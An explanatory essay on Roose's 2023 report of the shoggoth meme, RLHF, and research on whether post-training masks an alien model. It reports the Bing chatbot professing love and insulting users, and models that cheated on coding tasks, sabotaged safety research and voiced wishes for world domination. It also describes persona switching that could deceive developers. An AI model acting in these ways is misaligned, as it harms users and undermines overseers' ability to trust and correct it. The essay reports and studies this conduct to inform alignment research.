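# Kevin Roose's 2023 report on the shoggoth meme among AI insiders

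## What did Roose report, and what does the picture show?

The shoggoth meme is a set of drawings that show a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, as a tentacled monster with a smiley-face mask. On 30 May 2023 Kevin Roose, a technology columnist at The New York Times, published an article about it headlined "Why an Octopus-like Creature Has Come to Symbolize the State of A.I." His main claim was that people in artificial intelligence had adopted the monster, which comes from H. P. Lovecraft's horror fiction, as an emblem of their own technology. The mask stands for the friendly manner that companies train into a chatbot, and the body for whatever lies underneath.

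O'Toole (2024), in *Meme in AI*, a post to the American Dialect Society's mailing list, reproduced two passages of the article, which provide a good independent record of Roose's wording. In one, Roose wrote that shoggoths "landed in the A.I. world" in December 2022, a month after OpenAI released ChatGPT. "The A.I. world" and "AI insiders" are both loose labels. Either could mean employees of the laboratories that build the models, the much wider field of researchers and engineers, or the online community that worries about AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people actually want). A picture could be common on the alignment community's Twitter feeds even if most working engineers had never seen it.

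### How a chatbot is made

The labels on the drawing refer to stages of training, so the joke needs a little engineering.

The first and largest stage is pre-training. A company gathers an enormous amount of text, most of it from the internet, and has the model predict what comes next. Given "She put the kettle on the", the model assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text. It might give "stove" a high probability and "moon" almost none. The training procedure then adjusts the model's internal numbers slightly to make the real continuation more probable. After a vast number of these adjustments, the result is a base model, such as GPT-3, which OpenAI presented in May 2020.

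A base model is trained only to continue text. Given the question "How do I get red wine out of a tablecloth?", it may produce an answer, five more questions about laundry, or a sarcastic reply from an imaginary stranger, because all of these follow such questions on the internet.

Companies turn a base model into an assistant through further training, called post-training. In supervised fine-tuning, they train the model on the same prediction task, but with a much smaller set of examples chosen to show how an assistant should reply. The political scientist Henry Farrell writes in *Shoggoths amongst us* (2023) that this stage can make a raw system sound more like a human being.

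The next stage is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Suppose the model gives two answers to the tablecloth question. One reads "Blot it, don't rub, then soak it in cold water." The other reads "Anyone who serves red wine over white linen deserves what they get." A human rater picks the first and doesn't need to explain why. Engineers usually collect many such choices as data, train a second model to predict which answer a rater would prefer, and use its predictions as a score. They then adjust the chatbot so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Farrell mentions racist epithets and bomb-making instructions as output that this stage makes rarer.

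The rater in this example judges answers without looking inside the model, which gives the meme most of its force. But RLHF changes the model's internal numbers, just as pre-training did, and it is harder to say whether "mask" is the right word for the result than the drawing suggests.

### Lovecraft's shoggoths

Writers on the meme date Lovecraft's novella to either 1931 or 1936. Lambert's *What's With the Shoggoths?*, a page from a course on post-training, explains that Lovecraft wrote it in 1931 and the magazine *Astounding Stories* published it in 1936.

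The narrator of Lovecraft's *At the Mountains of Madness* is an explorer who reads the history of a dead Antarctic city from the carvings on its walls. The aliens who built the city, the Old Ones, manufactured the shoggoths as "ideal slaves" for heavy work. A shoggoth was a shapeless mass of jelly about fifteen feet across. The Old Ones used hypnotic suggestion to make it grow whatever limbs or organs a task required, including organs of sight and speech in imitation of its masters.

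Over time, the Old Ones forgot how to create new life and had to make do with the creatures they already had. The shoggoths multiplied by splitting and acquired "a dangerous degree of accidental intelligence". They began to reshape themselves without orders, often into forms that earlier orders had implanted. Eventually the Old Ones had to fight a war to subdue them. They won completely and then broke the shoggoths in, Lovecraft wrote, as cowboys tamed wild horses.

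*A dangerous degree of accidental intelligence*, a post on the linguistics blog Language Log, collects passages that suggest why comparing shoggoths with language models makes sense. In one, newly bred shoggoths take spoken commands and seem to converse with the Old Ones by mimicking their voices.

Most retellings overstate how clear it is that the shoggoths meant to rebel. *The LLM shoggoth meme is weirder than you think*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, points out that Lovecraft gave them no motive, and treats the war as closer to a machine's malfunction than to a conscious uprising. That probably goes a little too far, since Lovecraft did credit them with a "separate and occasionally stubborn volition". But in the same sentence he wrote that this volition echoed the will of the Old Ones without always obeying it. Lovecraft's shoggoths are at least as much mimics as rebels, and a reader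 can apply either trait to language models.

### The drawing of 30 December 2022

The drawing began as a reply. On 30 December 2022 the Twitter user @lovetheusers wrote that humans "can't accept the truth about GPT-3" and had therefore modified it to be understandable. Goujon and Ricci, in *Shoggoth with Smiley Face*, a study of how the meme circulated, add that the same user called GPT-3 a mirror, which they interpret as a mirror of the humanity in its training text. Another user, @TetraspaceWest, answered with a picture. (Goujon and Ricci date it to 31 December. The difference is probably one of time zones, since O'Toole records the time as 6:23 in the evening, and if that is New York time it was already past midnight in Paris.)

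The picture is a crude black-and-white sketch made in Microsoft Paint. Two tentacled creatures, near mirror images of each other, stand side by side on a blank background. The words "GPT-3" appear above the left one and "GPT-3 + RLHF" above the right one. The only other difference is a small smiley-face mask on one of the right creature's tentacles. *Shoggoth with Smiley Face*, an entry in the online meme encyclopedia Know Your Meme, shows the post with a modest 621 likes and about 71,000 views after a little over two months.

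The picture's argument depends on its proportions. The two bodies match, so human feedback has apparently not changed the creature itself. The mask is tiny and covers almost none of the monster, so it would fool only someone who looked at nothing else.

The sketch is only a loose diagram of ChatGPT. Goujon and Ricci note that the model OpenAI had modified to make ChatGPT was GPT-3.5. The sketch also leaves out supervised fine-tuning, which a later version represented as a human face. The monster is only loosely based on Lovecraft. Goujon and Ricci trace its outline to Gl'bgolyb, a giant tentacled being from the webcomic *Homestuck*. Lovecraft's shoggoths have no fixed outline, and the beings "shaped like octopi" in his novella are a different species. The phrase "octopus-like creature" in Roose's headline fits the drawing better than it fits Lovecraft's shoggoths.

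In the passage that O'Toole reproduced, the picture's creator, @TetraspaceWest, told Roose over Twitter that the creature stood for something that "thinks in a way that humans don't understand", a way totally different from human thought. Roose reported that the comparison did not necessarily imply that a language model was evil or sentient, only that its true nature might be unknowable.

This is a more modest idea than many people have taken from the picture. O'Toole takes it to mean that AI systems are indifferent to human needs and that the mask lets them pretend to care. Farrell thinks the meme's implied political lesson is that language models may be untrustworthy servants that will devour us if they get the chance. Pretending and devouring both require a creature with purposes of its own. The explanation @TetraspaceWest gave Roose requires only that the creature be strange, which doesn't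 imply that it wants anything.

### "Glimpsing the shoggoth"

In early February 2023, before Roose reported on the meme, Microsoft gave a limited group of testers access to a new version of its Bing search engine, which included a chatbot that ran on OpenAI's technology. Roose talked to the chatbot for two hours on the evening of Tuesday 14 February and came away "deeply unsettled" and "even frightened", Fortune (2023) reported.

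The chatbot told Roose that its real name was Sydney, that it wanted to escape the search engine, that it was in love with him, and that he was not happily married. WHYY's *Microsoft’s new AI chatbot has been saying some ‘crazy and unhinged things’* (2023) describes how Roose tried to change the subject by asking for help buying a rake. The chatbot gave him a detailed list of things to consider, then returned to the topic of love.

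One of Roose's friends in the industry congratulated him on "glimpsing the shoggoth", according to *Behold the AI Shoggoth*, an essay for The Economist (Farrell and Shalizi, 2023). The phrase refers to a moment when a chatbot stops behaving like an assistant and the user takes its output as a view of what is underneath. Lambert calls such moments a second branch of the meme's lore.

Other people had similar encounters. WHYY describes how the same chatbot insulted the looks of Matt O'Brien, an Associated Press reporter, and compared him to Hitler, Pol Pot and Stalin. Mollman (2023), in *You are irrelevant and doomed*, reported on a complaint that Ben Schmidt, an executive at the information-mapping firm Nomic, had spotted on Microsoft's support forum. Deepa Gupta, a user in India, had posted it on 23 November 2022, a week before ChatGPT came out, and had copied in abusive replies from a Microsoft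 chatbot called Sydney. Mollman could not confirm that the replies were genuine, but Microsoft confirmed that Sydney was the codename of a chat feature it had begun testing in India in late 2020.

Microsoft gave a more mundane explanation than a hidden monster. Jordi Ribas, who ran the company's search and AI work, wrote that very long sessions "can confuse the underlying chat model" and lead to answers in a tone the company did not intend. He added that Microsoft had temporarily capped the number of interactions users could have with the chatbot. Yusuf Mehdi, another vice president, told NPR that there had been a handful of bad cases among many thousands of testers.

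The transcript alone isn't enough to tell which description is better. But it fits awkwardly with the creator's account of the meme, because nothing about Sydney was totally different from human thought. A jealous admirer who wants someone else's husband is a familiar character in fiction, and a model trained on a large part of the internet has many examples to draw on. Roose may therefore have seen a second mask.

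### What there is to test

Independent accounts identify two people whom Roose relied on. One was @TetraspaceWest, the meme's creator, who could explain what the picture was meant to represent. The other was the friend in the industry, whose remark shows that at least one person working in technology used the phrase in conversation and expected Roose to understand it. Neither can tell us how common the meme was. Farrell and Shalizi also report Roose's view that it captures the "anxieties" of tech people about language models, but two informants are weak evidence for the mood of such a large group. In these accounts, the article's clearest qualification is that the creature may be unknowable and is not necessarily evil or sentient.

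Three separate claims tend to travel together under Roose's headline, and they need different evidence.

The first claim is that AI insiders shared the meme. This depends on who posted it or wore it on a T-shirt, and when. The answer may differ between laboratory staff, the wider field and the alignment community.

Sharing the meme is weak evidence that people believed its message. Goujon and Ricci describe the early drawings as a shibboleth by which professionals and enthusiasts recognised one another, which would work whether or not anyone believed the message. People also share jokes because they are funny. Even the creator's attitude has caused some confusion. A commenter on *The LLM shoggoth meme is weirder than you think* objected to the word "satirizing" and insisted that the creator, @TetraspaceWest, agreed with the idea that RLHF merely masks an alien model.

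The third claim is that the picture is true, meaning that training on human feedback leaves an alien model intact behind a pleasant surface. Widespread belief, in the laboratories or elsewhere, can't establish this, but researchers can investigate it directly by studying what happens inside a language model during training.

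## Was the meme really an in-joke among AI insiders?

Roose's phrase "the A.I. world" fits the alignment community better than it fits laboratory staff. In early 2023 the best-known versions of the drawing came from pseudonymous Twitter users, several of them close to the alignment debate. The histories of the meme name only one researcher from a major laboratory who shared it. The meme had also stopped being a private joke well before Roose wrote about it, because Elon Musk had posted it and an OpenAI board member had explained it to a large audience.

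### How the picture travelled

The first alterations were small. On 14 January 2023 the Twitter user @repligate, who posts under the name Janus, gave the masked monster a speech bubble: "I simply exhibit the behaviors that were engineered into my programming". ChatGPT often produced disclaimers of this kind, and Goujon and Ricci interpret the caption to mean that OpenAI was responsible for the faults people found in the chatbot. Know Your Meme counted 216 likes and 19,700 views for the tweet. On 26 January @TetraspaceWest added colour to the picture to mark an essay by the blogger Scott Alexander that discussed it. Many later copies were based on this version, which had a green monster with an acid-yellow mask.

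Lambert says the most-shared version is a drawing that @anthrupad posted on 5 February. It is much more elaborate than the original sketch, and three arrows link its parts to stages of training. The monster's body and huge mouth stand for pre-training (labelled "unsupervised learning"), a pinkish human face for supervised fine-tuning, and a yellow smiley for RLHF. The post had a little over 400 likes a month later.

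The label for RLHF also contains the words "cherry on top", a joke for specialists who know Yann LeCun's cake analogy. In 2016 LeCun, then a researcher at Facebook, compared machine learning to a cake. Most of the cake was unsupervised learning, the icing was supervised learning, and the cherry was reinforcement learning, because it supplies so little information by comparison.

People could understand Musk's version without that background. On 22 February he posted a greenish monster, made with the image generator Midjourney, under the sort of polite boilerplate chatbots use to decline requests. The post got 72,000 likes before he deleted it, about 116 times as many as Know Your Meme recorded for the original drawing. Most of the people who liked it are very unlikely to have been AI insiders, even by a loose definition.

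The same month, the smiley-face mask appeared in a national magazine. Time's *Bing's AI Is Threatening Users. That's No Laughing Matter* (2023) quoted Connor Leahy, who ran the London AI safety company Conjecture, as saying that laboratories were "putting a nice little mask" on alien systems. He didn't use the word "shoggoth" in the passages Time printed.

In early March, Helen Toner used @anthrupad's drawing in a Twitter thread to explain the three training stages, and ended the thread with LeCun's cake analogy. Toner worked at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and sat on OpenAI's board. Goujon and Ricci put the thread's views at nearly 700,000, roughly ten times as many as the original drawing had.

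Goujon and Ricci correctly place the thread at the beginning of March 2023, but their footnote links to the wrong post. Twitter (now X) includes the time of posting in each post's identification number, and the number in their link gives 12 March 2024. Lambert links to a post whose number gives 4 March 2023. That post is almost certainly the thread, because Know Your Meme added its entry on 8 March 2023, which Goujon and Ricci write was four days after the thread.

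The Know Your Meme entry listed twenty versions of the picture. On 12 April, almost seven weeks before Roose's article, the investor Ian Hogarth published an essay in the Financial Times that Goujon and Ricci include among the press articles that used the shoggoth. Lambert adds that by May the drawing had appeared in a widely read engineering guide to RLHF.

None of these histories mentions a March 2023 post in which Alexandr Wang, the co-founder of Scale AI, supposedly showed off shoggoth tote bags. The bags are plausible, since Goujon and Ricci report stickers, clothing, mugs, badges and soft toys, but the post remains unconfirmed. Even if genuine, the post would be weak evidence about the laboratories, because Scale AI is a supplier to them. The company tags text, images and videos to improve the data that other companies use for training, according to a description that MIT News reproduces.

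### What 1,271 posts reveal

Goujon and Ricci's 2024 study is the most systematic evidence on how the meme spread. They searched X for posts that contained "shoggoth" or the misspelling "shogoth" along with at least one of "ai", "ia" (its French equivalent), "rlhf", "reinforcement", "learning" or "artificial intelligence". The search returned 2,520 posts. After cleaning, they had 1,271 posts and 630 images from February 2014 to January 2024. They don't specify what they removed, but the query would have matched unrelated posts, such as those about learning to draw a shoggoth, so it isn't surprising that they removed about half.

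That total is small for the emblem of an industry, but the search only matches written text. The original drawing, as Know Your Meme reproduces it, came with no words except the labels inside the picture, and the text on Musk's monster was also part of the image. Goujon and Ricci also drew on press articles, blogs, preprints and forum discussions, which helped them trace individual posts like these. But the count probably leaves out many people who shared the picture without naming the monster, and they may have been the ones most in on the joke.

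The study also found that people had compared AI with shoggoths long before ChatGPT. In June 2015 someone leaked to Reddit a picture that one of Google's neural networks had produced. It showed a slug-like thing covered in eyes, as if several animals had melted together. Google's researchers had found a way to make an image-recognition network exaggerate whatever patterns it detected in a photograph, and they released the code in July as DeepDream. In one of the nearly 190 comments on the leaked picture, an anonymous user asked, "it created Shoggoth?"

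For the next seven years, people spotted shoggoths in the pictures the software produced, and later they asked image generators such as DALL·E and Midjourney to draw the creature. The shoggoth first stood for the model itself in the sketch of December 2022.

Goujon and Ricci arranged the images by visual similarity and got sixteen groups. Four contain successive versions of the smiley-face drawing, and another contains @anthrupad's work. The rest include:

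- early DeepDream creatures, general Lovecraft references and other tentacled monsters;
- scientific references, masks, and attempts to talk chatbots out of their safety training;
- press coverage and crossovers with other memes;
- physical goods, with a separate group for soft toys and figurines;
- a "Shoggoth Girlfriend" motif, which portrays women as attentive on the surface and manipulative underneath.

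Many of these images have little to do with any theory of how language models work. Someone can buy a plush monster or adapt the drawing to complain about a girlfriend without taking a position on RLHF.

Posts about the meme on X stayed rare until the end of 2022, rose exponentially from February 2023 and then gradually declined. Roose's article interrupted the decline only briefly. Interest on X was therefore already falling when he reported on the meme, and his article can't be the reason it had spread.

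Goujon and Ricci compare the early drawings to a shibboleth, the word in the Bible whose pronunciation the Gileadites used to identify their enemies, the Ephraimites. The sketch labelled "GPT-3 + RLHF" was a milder test of the same kind, because people had to know what RLHF was to get the joke. Sharing it let others know that you belonged, which Goujon and Ricci call "letting-know". They contrast this with "knowing-how", where people use the picture to teach others about the models.

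These two uses reinforced each other for a while. Outsiders saw a cryptic monster and asked what it meant, which gave people like Toner a reason to explain it. But once a thread with nearly 700,000 views had explained the meme, knowing it was no longer much of a sign that someone was an insider. If the meme was ever an in-joke in the strict sense, it was mainly in December 2022 and January 2023.

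The group that understood the meme was broad, since a hobbyist who followed alignment debates on Twitter could get the joke as easily as an engineer at OpenAI.

### Who the known sharers were

The people whom these sources name fall into rough groups, according to their position in early 2023.

| Position | Known sharers |
|---|---|
| Laboratory staff | Andrej Karpathy (OpenAI) |
| Executives and board members | Helen Toner (OpenAI's board), Elon Musk (Tesla and Twitter), Connor Leahy (Conjecture; the mask image only) |
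| Alignment and rationalist community | @TetraspaceWest, @repligate, Eliezer Yudkowsky |
| Outside these groups, or affiliation unclear | @anthrupad, @AlvaroDeMenard, @BasedBeffJezos |

Some of the entries are debatable. Leahy belongs to the alignment community as much as to the executives. Musk had not yet launched his AI company, xAI. Karpathy was a founding member of OpenAI's research team and later worked at Tesla. According to his website, he was back at OpenAI from 2023 to 2024. Goujon and Ricci give no date for Karpathy's post, so he may have shared the picture before he returned.

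Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that works on alignment, and LessWrong, the forum at the centre of the online rationalist community. That community has worried about powerful AI for many years. Farrell credits it with having "spawned the meme", and the early history supports this. Janus, for example, had published an influential theory of language models on LessWrong in September 2022.

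None of this shows what share of laboratory employees knew the meme, let alone what share agreed with it. Those shares can't be worked out from posts on X. Many users don't list an employer. An engineer who saw the drawing on a colleague's laptop or in an internal chat left no public trace, and one who thought it was silly had little reason to post about it. Likes and views don't help either, because they come from everyone on the site.

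If ten of a laboratory's 400 employees post the drawing, anywhere from ten to all 400 could recognise it, and perhaps none think it is accurate.

An inexpensive poll could settle the matter by showing the drawing to a random sample of employees and asking whether they had seen it before and, separately, whether they thought it was accurate. No laboratory or outside researcher seems to have published such a poll.

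### What researchers knew about alignment

The nearest substitute is a survey of how well AI researchers know the alignment community's ideas. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had written papers for NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. Field also approached about 100 doctoral students, about 20 LinkedIn contacts and the fellows of an AI safety programme in Cambridge. In total, 111 experts took part, and Field estimated the response rate at 10%.

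Respondents rated their familiarity with each concept on a five-step scale from "Never heard of it" to "Know it well".

| Concept | Had never heard of it, or had only heard of it | Knew it well or a fair amount |
|---|---|---|
| The AI alignment problem | 33% | 47% |
| Scalable oversight (supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors) | 58% | 23% |
| Instrumental convergence (the tendency of agents with different goals to seek the same things, such as self-preservation) | 63% | 21% |
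| Coherent extrapolated volition (having AI pursue what humanity would want if it were wiser and better informed) | 77% | 8% |

Field's abstract overstates the gap by reporting that only 21% had "heard of" instrumental convergence. That is the share who knew it well or fairly well. About 16% more knew a little, and some of the remaining 63% had at least come across the term. The ignorance also extended beyond alignment, as 43% were just as unfamiliar with empirical risk minimisation, a standard idea in machine learning theory.

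The survey is a poor substitute for a poll about the meme. Two-thirds of the respondents were academics. Only 16% worked in industry, which is about 18 people at most, and they could have come from any company that employs machine-learning engineers. Field must also have run the survey at least a year after Roose's article, because one of the texts respondents read, Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, appeared in June 2024. People who already cared about AI safety may also have been more willing to reply.

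People who knew about alignment also hadn't necessarily seen the meme, and people who had seen it didn't necessarily know about alignment. A researcher could follow the alignment literature closely and never open Twitter, while many of Musk's followers saw the meme without having heard of the alignment problem. Understanding the joke required some knowledge of RLHF, which Field did not ask about.

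Still, the results make it unlikely that Roose's claim holds for the whole AI field. A third of these researchers had at most heard of the alignment problem in 2024, so a drawing from the alignment community on Twitter was probably not widely known across the field in May 2023. Staff at the AI laboratories worked on the models the drawing depicts, so presumably more of them had seen it, but this is a guess because nobody has measured it.

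Field's survey is no better as a measure of belief. Although most respondents barely knew the term "instrumental convergence", 51% agreed that sufficiently advanced AI systems will spontaneously develop drives for self-preservation and control, and 37% agreed that future AIs will be tools without goals of their own. Researchers evidently form views on such questions without knowing the alignment community's vocabulary, and they could also do so without knowing its cartoons. Neither statement is about whether RLHF leaves an alien model underneath.

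### Joking and not joking

Some of the people who used the picture were plainly having fun. On 7 March 2023 the account @BasedBeffJezos asked, "What if the real shoggoth was the doomers we made along the way?" The account's name included "e/acc", short for effective accelerationism, a movement that wants AI development to go faster. The joke used the shoggoth to mock "doomers", the movement's name for people who expect a catastrophe.

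Others meant the image as a serious description of the technology. In a Time interview about why Microsoft's chatbot was a warning, Leahy said that language models were not becoming less alien as they became more powerful, and that an unexpected prompt could expose a "massive underbelly of insanity" behind the smiley face.

jimrandomh, a commenter on the Know Your Meme entry, expected most laypeople to assume that the meme was facetious and that the professionals who build these systems understand them and aren't afraid. The commenter disagreed, writing that the meme and its variants were "entirely unironic attempts to communicate what these systems are" and that humanity was not on track to survive. The comment received 18 votes. Another comment, which complained that companies had restricted their chatbots so heavily that they were no longer enjoyable, received 30.

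## Does training on human feedback only mask an alien model?

The drawing correctly shows a chatbot as mostly the product of pre-training. But research since 2023 gives little support to the masked-shoggoth view, which holds that the model has its own goals and only pretends to be a friendly assistant. When researchers push a chatbot out of its usual role, they mostly get other characters, and they have found that post-training changes more than surface behavior. Some doubt remains because the available tools are best at finding familiar things and because companies have greatly expanded post-training since the picture first circulated.

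### The case for the mask

During pre-training, a model trains on trillions of words and parts of words, while post-training can use a tiny fraction of that. In 2023 Zhou and colleagues proposed the "superficial alignment hypothesis", which holds that a model learns its knowledge and abilities "almost entirely during pre-training", and that later training teaches it which style of answer to use with people. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) aims to make this hypothesis precise. Zhou and colleagues had found that 1,000 examples were enough to fit a base model to users' preferences. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) reports a similar result for reasoning, in which a model fine-tuned on 1,000 examples roughly matched o1-preview, an early reasoning model from OpenAI.

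The mathematics of RLHF seems to point the same way. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the usual objective. In slightly simpler notation, engineers adjust the model to make this quantity as large as possible:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,y}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\,\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})\big]$$

- $x$ is a prompt, and $y$ is an answer the model gives to it. $\mathbb{E}$ means an average, over many prompts and answers in the first term and over prompts in the second.
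- $\pi$ is the model in training, or more exactly the probabilities it assigns to possible answers.
- $r(x,y)$ is the score from the second model, the one that predicts raters' choices.
- $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model, usually a frozen copy from before this stage began.
- $D_{\text{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the new probabilities have moved from the reference model's. It is zero if they match, and it grows as the new model favours answers that the reference model considered unlikely.
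- $\beta$ sets the price of moving away.

Engineers include the penalty because the scoring model makes mistakes, and without the penalty the chatbot could end up giving only a few strange answers that exploit those mistakes. But the penalty also fits the mask argument. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives a theorem that the best solution is the reference model reweighted towards high-scoring answers, with the new probability of each answer proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$.

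Suppose the reference model answers the question about the wine-stained tablecloth politely 10% of the time and rudely 90% of the time, and that polite answers score 2 points and rude ones 0. With $\beta = 1$, the ideal chatbot is polite about 45% of the time. With $\beta = 0.2$, it is polite more than 99.9% of the time. An answer that the reference model would never give keeps a probability of zero, whatever its score, so in theory RLHF only changes the probabilities of answers the model could already give.

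That supports the mask argument less than it seems to. Going from 10% to 99.9% is a big change in behaviour. The formula also compares answers and doesn't measure how much the model has changed inside. And the reference model is "most often the instruction tuned model", according to Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). In that case the penalty ties the chatbot to an earlier version of the assistant, not directly to the raw model that the meme depicts as a monster.

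Critics also dispute the superficial alignment hypothesis itself. As *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* recounts, Lambert and others showed that on many tasks a model needs a lot of post-training before its performance levels off. The disagreement is partly about what it means for a model to "have" an ability it can't yet use easily.

Even if the hypothesis were entirely correct, it wouldn't establish the masked-shoggoth view. If post-training changes very little, a chatbot is still mostly a base model, which companies train only to continue text. Someone would still have to show that a model develops its own goals during that training.

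### Early rivals to the monster

*Simulators*, which Janus published in September 2022, offered a rival account before the drawing existed. Scott Alexander explained it to a wider audience on Astral Codex Ten in January 2023. Early writers on alignment had imagined three kinds of advanced AI: an agent with a built-in goal, a genie that follows orders, and an oracle that answers questions. Janus argued that GPT models instead simulate how a text would continue, much as physics determines how a falling rock keeps moving.

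Alexander retells a story from the essay in which someone asked a GPT model a question and got a stupid answer. The user then asked how a super-smart AI would answer it, and got a smart answer. The model could already produce the better answer, but the first prompt didn't look like the start of a text that contained it.

Alexander applied the same idea to ChatGPT. Before reading Janus and another blogger, Nostalgebraist, he had assumed that RLHF turned a simulator into something like a good oracle or genie. He came to think that the model could still only simulate, and that RLHF had restricted it to a single character, the "Helpful, Harmless, and Honest Assistant". In his view, it would have claimed to be Darth Vader if the raters had rewarded it for doing so.

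Alexander named two parts of the essay after the masked and maskless shoggoths and still called the technology alien, but he described the underlying model as having no goals of its own. A person whose job was to predict the text of an old manuscript might call a librarian at Oxford to find out what it said. He wrote that GPT doesn't consider such plans, even though ChatGPT could probably explain how to make the call. He thought the danger lay in the character being simulated, because a simulator that successfully simulates an agent with bad goals could do harm even if the simulator itself had no goals.

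Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds took a similar position in *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (2023), in the same month as Roose's article. They wrote that the simulator has no agency of its own and that "it is role-play all the way down". They cited Roose's report on the Bing chatbot, among others, and attributed the chatbot's declarations of love to the familiar plot of the love triangle.

They also described a test in which a user asks a chatbot to think of an object for a game of twenty questions, plays until giving up, and has it reveal the object. If the user then regenerates that last reply, the chatbot will sometimes name a different object that also fits all its earlier answers, which couldn't happen if it had settled on one at the start. They argued that its character is similarly unsettled. However, their paper concentrated on base models, so it doesn't rule out that later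 training creates something more stable.

*Why do we assume there is a "real" shoggoth behind the LLM?*, a LessWrong post from March 2023, compared the meme to a shell game, in which the victim keeps guessing which shell hides the ball after the scammer has removed it. Perhaps a language model is likewise a pile of masks with no true identity underneath.

Several people replied that the shoggoth was meant to be whatever process predicts the next piece of text, not another character, and that nobody could talk to it. The essayist Gwern later replied that masks don't compute anything, and asked, "where does any of the acting actually happen?" Gwern preferred to imagine a single actor under the mask who infers who is speaking and imitates them.

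Gwern is right that something has to do the acting. But a process can do that without wanting anything, just as a games console can run both the hero and the villain. Another commenter pointed out that people were using "goal" in two senses. A model can behave as if it aims to predict text well, which only describes what it does. A much stronger claim is that the model represents some desired outcome and chooses its outputs by comparing the world with it. The masked-shoggoth view depends on the stronger claim, and nobody in the thread had evidence for it.

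### The persona selection model

The most detailed recent treatment is *The Persona Selection Model* (2026) by Marks, Lindsey and Olah, researchers at Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude. They put Janus's idea into a form that researchers can compare with experiments. They argue that pre-training teaches a model to simulate many personas, including real people, fictional heroes and robots from science fiction, and that post-training then selects and refines one persona, the Assistant.

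The selection works roughly like updating a belief on evidence. Each training example pairs a prompt with a reply, and personas that would have given that reply become more likely. Say a model starts out treating the Assistant as 90% likely to be conscientious and 10% likely to be malicious. A malicious programmer might slip an unexplained security hole into a piece of code half the time, and a conscientious one 1% of the time. After one example with such a hole, the Assistant is about 85% likely to be malicious. (Real training moves in much smaller steps, and the numbers are invented.)

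*Simulators* describes characters that come and go with the text. *Where is the Mind?* (2026), a philosophical paper, explains that on the newer account the Assistant is a "privileged persona" that post-training makes stable. That stability makes it reasonable to ask what the Assistant wants. It is harder to say whether anything else in the system also wants something.

Marks and colleagues describe a range of answers, three of which are most relevant to the meme.

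| View | Where goals can come from | What to expect |
|---|---|---|
| Masked shoggoth | The model itself, which plays the Assistant for its own reasons | Knowing the Assistant's character isn't enough to predict the chatbot. In very unfamiliar situations, the model may drop every persona and pursue alien goals. |
| Router | The personas, plus a simple mechanism that chooses between them | Each reply still sounds like some persona, but the choice of persona may serve a goal that no persona has. |
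| Operating system | The personas only | All goal-directed behaviour belongs to a persona. The model neutrally runs the simulation. |

The router view is the least familiar. Suppose a company trains a chatbot to keep users engaged. The model could learn to switch personalities when it estimates that the user is getting bored. The system as a whole would then behave as if it were trying to hold the user's attention, even though none of the personalities would be.

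The same arrangement could deceive people even if none of the model's characters lies. In another example, a model can play Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge ends in 2020. Its developers train it to deny knowing what happened at the 2024 Olympics. It could learn to play a dishonest Alice, or it could switch to Bob, who really doesn't know, whenever the Olympics come up.

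A router is simple compared with the personas, though, and its "goal" is probably easy to guess from its training. It can act only through a persona, so it can't take the mask off.

### Familiar characters inside the model

Much of the evidence comes from interpretability research, which studies what happens inside a model as it produces text. One common tool, the sparse autoencoder, breaks a model's internal activity into "features", each of which tends to become active when a particular idea is present.

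Marks and colleagues report that these tools, when built for a base model, usually still work on its post-trained version, so post-training seems to leave most of the features in place. The Assistant also shares features with characters in stories. When Claude Opus 4.5 failed to reveal something it knew, a feature for "holding back one's true thoughts" became active. The same feature responds to stories about people who conceal their feelings. When researchers artificially turned up features for secrecy or sarcasm, the Assistant became secretive or sarcastic.

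In a related study summarised by Anthropic, researchers prompted three openly available models (Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B) to each play 275 character types, from editor to ghost, and recorded the models' internal activity. They found that the characters differed mainly in how much they resembled the Assistant. Consultants and analysts were at one end of this "Assistant Axis", and ghosts, hermits and leviathans were at the other.

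The researchers also found a very similar axis in base versions of some of the models, where it was already associated with therapists, consultants and coaches. The friendly character that the meme depicts as a mask therefore seems to have existed in the models before training on human feedback.

Pushing the models away from the Assistant made some of them invent human backstories and claim years of professional experience. With a stronger push, they sometimes produced mystical, poetic prose. People also write odd prose like this. But the researchers built their map from characters, so they could only have found directions that distinguish one character from another, and might have missed a process with no character.

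The study does support the meme's warning that the friendly manner is fragile. In simulated conversations, the models stayed close to the Assistant when answering coding questions, but drifted away during therapy-like talks and philosophical questions about AI. The researchers also tested 1,100 prompts designed to get around the models' safety training. Keeping the models' internal activity within its normal range along the axis cut the rate of harmful responses by roughly half.

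Another line of evidence is what researchers call emergent misalignment, which Betley and colleagues found by accident in 2025. They trained models to write insecure computer code, and the models also began to express a desire to harm people or take over the world. This could easily look like a glimpse of the shoggoth, since a narrow change in training seems to have removed the mask.

Marks and colleagues describe a study in which Wang and colleagues examined the internals of GPT-4o after training of this kind. A feature they called "toxic persona" controlled the bad behaviour most strongly, and turning it up or down made the misbehaviour more or less severe. In pre-training documents, the feature responds to quotations from morally questionable characters, so the persona came from human writing.

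The fix for emergent misalignment also fits the persona account. Anthropic's *The persona selection model*, a short summary for general readers, describes an experiment in which training Claude to cheat on coding tasks also led it to sabotage safety research and express a desire for world domination. When the training prompts explicitly asked it to cheat, it no longer expressed that desire. Cheating on request doesn't imply a bad character, just as playing a bully in a school play doesn't make a child a bully.

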